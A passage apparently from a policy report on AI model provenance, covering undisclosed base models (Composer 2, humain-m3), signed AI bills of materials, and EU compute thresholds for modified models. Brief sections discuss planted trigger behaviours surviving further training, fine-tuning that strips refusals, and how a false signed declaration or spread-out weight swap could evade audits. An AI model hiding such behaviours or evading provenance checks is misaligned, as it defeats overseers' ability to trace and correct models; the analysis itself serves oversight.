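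A user probing Cursor's API settings then found an internal identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a commentary published the day after the launch, interprets "kimi-k2p5" as Kimi K2.5 and "rl" as reinforcement learning. The number 0317 looks like a date, 17 March, which was two days before the launch.

According to the same commentary, Moonshot's head of pre-training pointed to similarities between the tokenizers and questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence. Two other employees posted that Cursor had no authorisation. All of these posts later disappeared.

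On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2. The statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, said Cursor accessed the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor then acknowledged that it should have named Kimi in its announcement. It later identified Kimi K2.5 as the parent model in its technical report, and Rush thanked the Kimi K2.5 and Fireworks teams in a summary of that report.

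Moonshot's statement settled whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5, but not whether Cursor had to credit the model visibly to customers. The commentary describes the same thresholds for K2.5 as for K2 and cites an estimate of about $2 billion for Cursor's annual revenue, or roughly $167 million a month. That is more than eight times the revenue threshold, so if the public licence applied, Cursor should have displayed a credit to Kimi in Composer 2's interface, which showed none. A separate commercial agreement could have set different terms, but neither company had published one when the commentary appeared.

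Earlier coding models than Composer 2 also had unnamed base models. Cursor had never disclosed the base model of its original Composer, released in October 2025. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, described the base of its SWE-1.5 model only as a strong open-source model. Outsiders believe it was Zhipu's GLM-4.6.

### humain-m3 and the question of who developed it

Humain, by contrast, named the parent of its Arabic model from the start, describing humain-m3 as "built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage" in its announcement on 3 September 2026. The model has 428 billion parameters. It averaged 89.37 percent on seven Arabic benchmarks, Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*.

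The declaration is still imprecise. "Lineage" could mean the weights MiniMax published in June or an earlier internal checkpoint, perhaps one without assistant training. The difference matters for safety because a checkpoint without assistant training would have had little refusal behaviour for further training to remove.

Humain offered a research preview of the model on its platform, Humain Node, before safety training was complete, and asked researchers and developers for feedback. GDN Online reported that Humain would publish the weights under MiniMax's community licence after safety training and alignment, which it hoped to finish the following month. Holding back the weights was a sensible precaution, because a company can change or withdraw a hosted preview but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. However, results from the preview may not apply to the model Humain eventually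 publishes.

It is harder to say who developed humain-m3. According to Humain's announcement, Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, which suggests that MiniMax trained it. Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who puts it differently. He says that MiniMax supplied the technical framework and initial weights for a model developed abroad, and that the Saudi side gained infrastructure it can control and upgrade.

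Which company to name as the developer probably depends on why someone is asking. A researcher who wants to know the learning rate or the share of replay data should ask MiniMax. Humain commissioned the model, offered the preview and planned the release, so it is the natural place to report harmful behaviour. The announcement does not make clear who chose the Arabic text or who would carry out the safety training. Naming a single developer would hide this division of work, so a provenance record would be more useful if it listed each company's part.

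### Asking the model

Asking a model to name its parent gives weak evidence, because the model has no access to a record of its own training. It produces a likely reply, which developers can change in post-training. Thomson's developers, for example, explicitly trained its answers about its identity. A company can also supply a name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation.

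A model can misidentify itself without any intention to deceive. It may call itself ChatGPT because its training text included conversations in which ChatGPT gave its name. A model distilled from Claude's answers might call itself Claude.

The value of an answer depends on how much more often a descendant would give it than an unrelated model would:

$$\text{odds after the answer}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{descendant})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{unrelated})}$$

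Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model descends from Kimi, which is odds of 1 to 4. The investigator asks the model what it is, and its answer is "Kimi". If 30 percent of Kimi's descendants and 10 percent of unrelated models would give that answer, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43 percent. If identity training has made the two rates almost equal, the answer barely changes the odds. Asking the same question a hundred times helps little, because all the answers reflect the same training.

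An unexpected answer from a model can still be a reason to run a proper test. The identifier in Cursor's software was better evidence than such an answer because it was a label from the company's own systems, probably written to help engineers track versions.

### Signed records and AI bills of materials

Digital signatures could make declarations harder to alter or deny. A developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing even one weight changes the code. The developer then lists the codes for the new model, its parent and the training data, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

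An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a system, such as parent models, datasets, software and licences. If every model had one, a program could trace declared parents back through several generations, and an investigator who found a fault in a parent could search for every declared descendant. A hash listed there would still identify the parent after its page had disappeared, as long as someone had kept a copy of the file.

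A valid signature shows that the key holder signed this list, that nobody has changed it since, and that a given file is the one it describes, but not that the list is true. A company could train a model from Kimi K2.5, sign a statement that training started from random weights, and pass every signature check. Comparing the two models' hashes would not expose the lie, because even nearly identical models have unrelated hashes.

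Omissions are just as hard to detect. A developer could list the parent model correctly but leave out the model that generated the synthetic training data. Customers of a hosted service also can't tell whether the company is running the model named in its signed declaration.

Checking a declaration requires other evidence. An auditor with both sets of weights could apply one of the fingerprint tests for descent. Alternatively, the developer could sign checkpoints throughout training, and the auditor could then repeat parts of the run. If a developer who claimed to have trained from scratch had swapped in another company's weights between two consecutive checkpoints out of 101, an auditor who repeated 10 of the 100 intervals at random would have a 10 percent chance of choosing the false one. Starting with the intervals where the weights changed most would work better. Spreading the replacement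 over many intervals would make each change smaller but give the auditor more false steps to find. This kind of audit needs the training data and a lot of computing power, and must allow for small differences in results between processors.

Horwitz and colleagues doubt that documentation rules can work. They compare model documentation to code documentation, which is widely recommended but rarely written, and point out that new rules would not help with the millions of models already online. This is a strong objection to relying on declarations for a whole repository, but a weaker one for commercial models, where a large customer can refuse to buy without a signed record. Their alternative, reconstructing descent from the weights, would not have worked for a hosted model like Composer 2.

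A signed record would have helped in that case only if someone had required it, because Cursor's announcement left the parent out instead of naming a false one. For humain-m3, a record with the parent's hash would show exactly which checkpoint training started from, and MiniMax and Humain could each sign for their own work. If a signed statement later proved false, customers and regulators would at least know who had made it.

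## How much further training makes a new model

Even a complete record of the models that a model was built from would not settle when a company that further trains someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result. The European Union's main test compares the computing power used for the further training with the amount used to train the original.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for a language model is

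$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. To process one token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token.

Thomson's large parent, Qwen3.5-397B, uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. One pass through the 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training therefore takes

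$$6 \times (17\times10^{9}) \times (200\times10^{9}) \approx 2.0\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Chen and colleagues instead multiplied the number of processors by the running time, the processors' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. They ran 128 processors for 1,021,968 seconds, almost 12 days. At a peak of $2.25\times10^{15}$ operations per second and 85 percent utilisation, that gives $2.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about 12 times the first estimate.

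The utilisation figure probably explains much of the gap. The team estimated it from training the smaller Thomson, and it may measure how long the processors were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did. If the first estimate is right, the large run reached only about 7 percent of peak speed. At 30 percent, which Chen and colleagues call a conservative assumption, the total would be $8.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The first estimate may also be too low, since a second full pass over the data would double it.

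Chen and colleagues estimate the large model's total at $4.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, including preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls for standardised estimation methods, and Thomson's figures show why they are needed.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain when this happens.

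The Commission's general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. As an indication of such a change, it uses this rule:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original compute. In that case, one of two fixed thresholds applies:

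- about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk
- about $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP otherwise.

These figures are a third of the $10^{25}$ FLOP above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities and a third of the $10^{23}$ FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and its data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Unless the model has systemic risk, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative duties, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

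If the parent has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, but the full guidelines call it only indicative. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown of changes up to the end of July 2026, lists no change to the rule. The summary gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, although the official document is from 2025.

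The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If Alibaba trains Qwen on another ten trillion tokens, the Commission still treats the result as the same model. The case of humain-m3 is less clear, because MiniMax appears to have trained it further on Humain's behalf. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions a model and puts it on the market is normally the provider. Humain could therefore be responsible in the EU even if the extra training used less than a third of the original model's training compute.

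### Applying the rule to Thomson

The main unknown is how many tokens Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on. For three possible counts, the table estimates the parent's compute as six times 17 billion times the number of tokens and shows Thomson's compute as a percentage of each threshold.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold (FLOP) | Continued pre-training, by formula | Continued pre-training, by hardware | All training, by hardware |
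|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained on 10 trillion tokens | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | 6% | 74% | 135% |
| Parent trained on 20 trillion tokens | $6.8\times10^{23}$ | 3% | 37% | 68% |
| Parent trained on 36 trillion tokens | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 2% | 20% | 38% |
| Parent's compute unknown | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | 61% | 750% | 1,380% |

Thomson probably falls below the one-third threshold. The only result above it in the first three rows combines a low token count with the high hardware estimate. That comparison also favours a finding that Thomson is new, because it measures the parent and the descendant by different methods. If the formula is used for both, the number of active parameters cancels out:

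$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}=\frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Continued pre-training alone would pass the threshold for a new model only if Qwen3.5 had originally been trained on fewer than 600 billion tokens, which is very unlikely for a model of its kind. The formula can't account for Thomson's reinforcement learning without a count of the tokens processed during that stage.

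Thomson is below the fallback threshold by the formula but far above it by the hardware estimate. The European Commission allows either method and expects the result to be accurate to within 30 percent, but these two results differ by a factor of 12. A second pass over the data would push the formula's result above the threshold too.

Thomson Reuters could argue that the fallback doesn't apply because it can estimate Alibaba's compute from the model's size and a plausible token count. It would have good reason to, because the ordinary threshold is about 37 times higher than the fallback for a parent model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Modifiers can therefore have more legal duties when the original developer doesn't disclose information about its training data.

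Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson stays out of the systemic-risk tier because its $4.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP is well below $10^{25}$. But under the Commission's instructions, cumulative compute includes the training behind any existing weights that a model starts from. Counting the parent's training on 36 trillion tokens brings the total to about $4.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

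### Applying it to Composer 2

Composer 2 is a much clearer case. After the model's launch, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from its base, Kimi K2.5, and the rest from Cursor's own training. If $s$ is the parent's share of the total, then

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}=\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If the parent model accounts for a quarter of the total compute ($s = 0.25$), Cursor used three times as much compute as the original training, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if the parent's share were more than 75 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on either company's token count.

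This depends on what Cursor included. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at a task, and for models without systemic risk the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Cursor also didn't explain whether its figure of a quarter referred to operations, processor time or cost. Composer 2 would still reach the threshold even if only a ninth of Cursor's compute counted. Continued pre-training alone may not have been enough, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not separate its compute from that of reinforcement learning in its main account of training.

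For the later Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85 percent, which is 5.7 times the parent's compute.

Whether Composer 2 also passes the systemic-risk threshold depends on how many tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters. The table assumes that the formula fits Kimi K2.5's training and that Cursor's figure of one quarter is accurate.

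| Assumed training of Kimi K2.5 | Parent's compute (FLOP) | Cursor's compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | $1.9\times10^{24}$ | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | $7.7\times10^{24}$ |
| 15 trillion tokens | $2.9\times10^{24}$ | $8.6\times10^{24}$ | $1.2\times10^{25}$ |
| 30 trillion tokens | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | $1.7\times10^{25}$ | $2.3\times10^{25}$ |

The total passes $10^{25}$ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. Cursor could then have the heavier duties even though its parent model, on these estimates, was below that threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, and this argument might succeed for a model specialised in coding.

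### California and New York

California and New York regulate only the largest training runs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model.

Under that definition alone, a small fine-tuning run on a very large model could count as creating a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that adds a small run to another company's model seems to fall outside the law. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further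 duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but applied it only to models whose compute cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Its duties applied to developers who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on such training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the original definitions are not a reliable guide to current duties.

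By the estimates above, training Thomson and its parent together took about 4% of California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and training Composer 2 and its parent took less than 25%. Composer 2 could therefore count as a new model with systemic risk in Europe while remaining below California's threshold.

### What compute misses

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Training Snowdon, the version of Qwen with altered political answers, took $5.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 210 processor-hours. That is roughly 1/500 of the hardware-based estimate for Thomson's continued pre-training. The model became much more politically neutral and did markedly worse in adversarial safety tests.

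The fine-tuning on doctor-patient consultations that cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusals was even smaller. If each of the 8,000 consultations had 500 tokens, the run used 4 million tokens. For a parent trained on 9 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would be 3 trillion, or 750,000 times as many. The Commission's general test could still cover such a change if it significantly affected systemic risk, but a developer who checks only the compute would miss it.

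A model can pass the one-third threshold for a new model and still be clearly descended from its parent. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Llemma, a mathematics model built from it, was trained on a further 750 billion, or 37.5 percent of the original amount. It would therefore count as a new model, yet the test for shared random weights linked it to Llama 2 with near certainty. Legal responsibility and descent are separate questions, so a provenance record should not replace the parent's name with the new provider's.

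The rule also counts all of the compute used in further training, even if the developer later discards most of its effect. Thomson's developers, for example, merged their further-trained weights with the earlier ones and kept only part of the change.

Successive modifications create another gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one company's modifications should be added together, and advises companies to track them. The problem is greater if the modifications come from different companies. Suppose each of five companies trains the previous one's model further, using 30 percent of the compute used to train it so far. If each company compares its run only with the model it started from, no run crosses the threshold, yet training the final model has taken $1.3^5 \approx 3.7$ times the original model's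 compute.

It is also unclear who must document changes below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the duty with the original provider, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. The firm recommends contracts that require modifiers to report their changes. Such contracts are impractical for published weights that anyone can download, and the original developer could lose its open-source exemption by adding conditions.

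### When an open-weight origin stops mattering

Thomson's developers plan to build later generations on their own earlier models. Chen and colleagues argue that after a few rounds, the original dependence on an open-weight model becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance".

This is convincing as an argument about business independence. With the weights, a working training process and its own data, Thomson Reuters can keep improving the model even if Alibaba stops publishing new ones. It also decides when to release updates and which values to train into the model. Chen and colleagues present this as greater independence, not complete independence, and accept that owning the whole training process would go further.

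The argument is weaker for inherited traits, because a new generation does not start from new weights. After $n$ rounds, the weights are

$$\theta_n=\theta_0+\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_n$$

where $\theta_0$ are Alibaba's weights and each $\Delta$ is the change from one round. If each change is $r$ times as large as $\theta_0$ and unrelated to the others, the cosine similarity to the original is about

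$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+nr^2}}$$

If each round of training changes the weights by a tenth of their original size, their similarity to the original weights is still 0.95 after ten rounds. If each change is half the original size, the similarity falls to 0.53, which is still far above the level expected for unrelated models of this size. The similarity would fall faster if every round changed the weights in the same direction.

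Similar weights don't prove that a particular behaviour has survived. Thomson's political answers changed sharply because its developers knew what to look for and trained against it. Traits that nobody tests for, such as a planted response to a rare phrase or a gap in knowledge that the new text doesn't fill, are more likely to persist.

Chen and colleagues reply that research on inherited properties is exploratory and aimed at desirable safety features, and that an open-weight developer has little incentive to remove harmless abilities in the same way. This reasonably answers the worry that a parent model might lack useful knowledge, but it doesn't address a developer who hides an unwanted behaviour, or mistakes in training data that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect.

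The number of generations is therefore a poor measure of whether origin still matters. A buyer worried about future supply may stop caring about origin after the first generation, but one worried about hidden behaviour has reason to keep the parent's name on record indefinitely, because it may take years for someone to discover a fault in Qwen3.5.

### Measuring changes in behaviour or risk

Regulators could look at what changed instead of how much training it took. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose two ways to measure a change in behaviour. The first gives each model a level in four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

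$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}\right|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's. If the levels go from (3.0, 2.5, 4.0, 3.5) to (3.2, 2.5, 4.8, 3.1), the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.4. Small changes in the same direction add up, so splitting one modification into stages would not hide it.

The second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, with a correction for chance:

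$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose a parent answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and its descendant 75, and they choose the same option on 78. Two independent models with those accuracies would agree on both the right answer and the same wrong answer in about

$$0.80\times0.75+0.20\times0.25\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx0.617$$

of cases. That makes $\kappa$ about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what independent models would achieve.

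Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models because it captures broad changes and depends less on the choice of test. They regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision and do not set one. Measuring ability levels would not detect the change in a model that has kept its knowledge but lost its refusals. The researchers suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave that for future work.

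EU law already has a risk-based test for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. The test depends partly on whether the system's intended purpose has changed, and the amount of compute is not decisive. The purpose criterion is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no single purpose.

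For a small developer, the compute rule is the easiest to follow. It requires a log of processors and hours, or a token count, plus a compute figure for the parent model. Comparing behaviour takes more work but little computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so putting 10,000 questions to two 7-billion-parameter models, at 1,000 tokens each, takes about $2.8\times10^{17}$ FLOP. Training one such model on 25 billion tokens of German medical text takes nearly 4,000 times as much.

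Choosing suitable tests and checking the graders is the harder part. A regulator could make this easier by publishing a standard set of questions and harmful requests, and asking developers to report results for both the parent model and its descendant. A full risk assessment would be much harder for a small company, because it may require specialists in biology or cybersecurity and people who try to break the model's safeguards. Requiring one after every fine-tuning run would discourage harmless projects. Most developers could afford a short safety test before and after training. If the model refused far fewer harmful requests afterward, that could trigger the full assessment, regardless of how much compute the training used.
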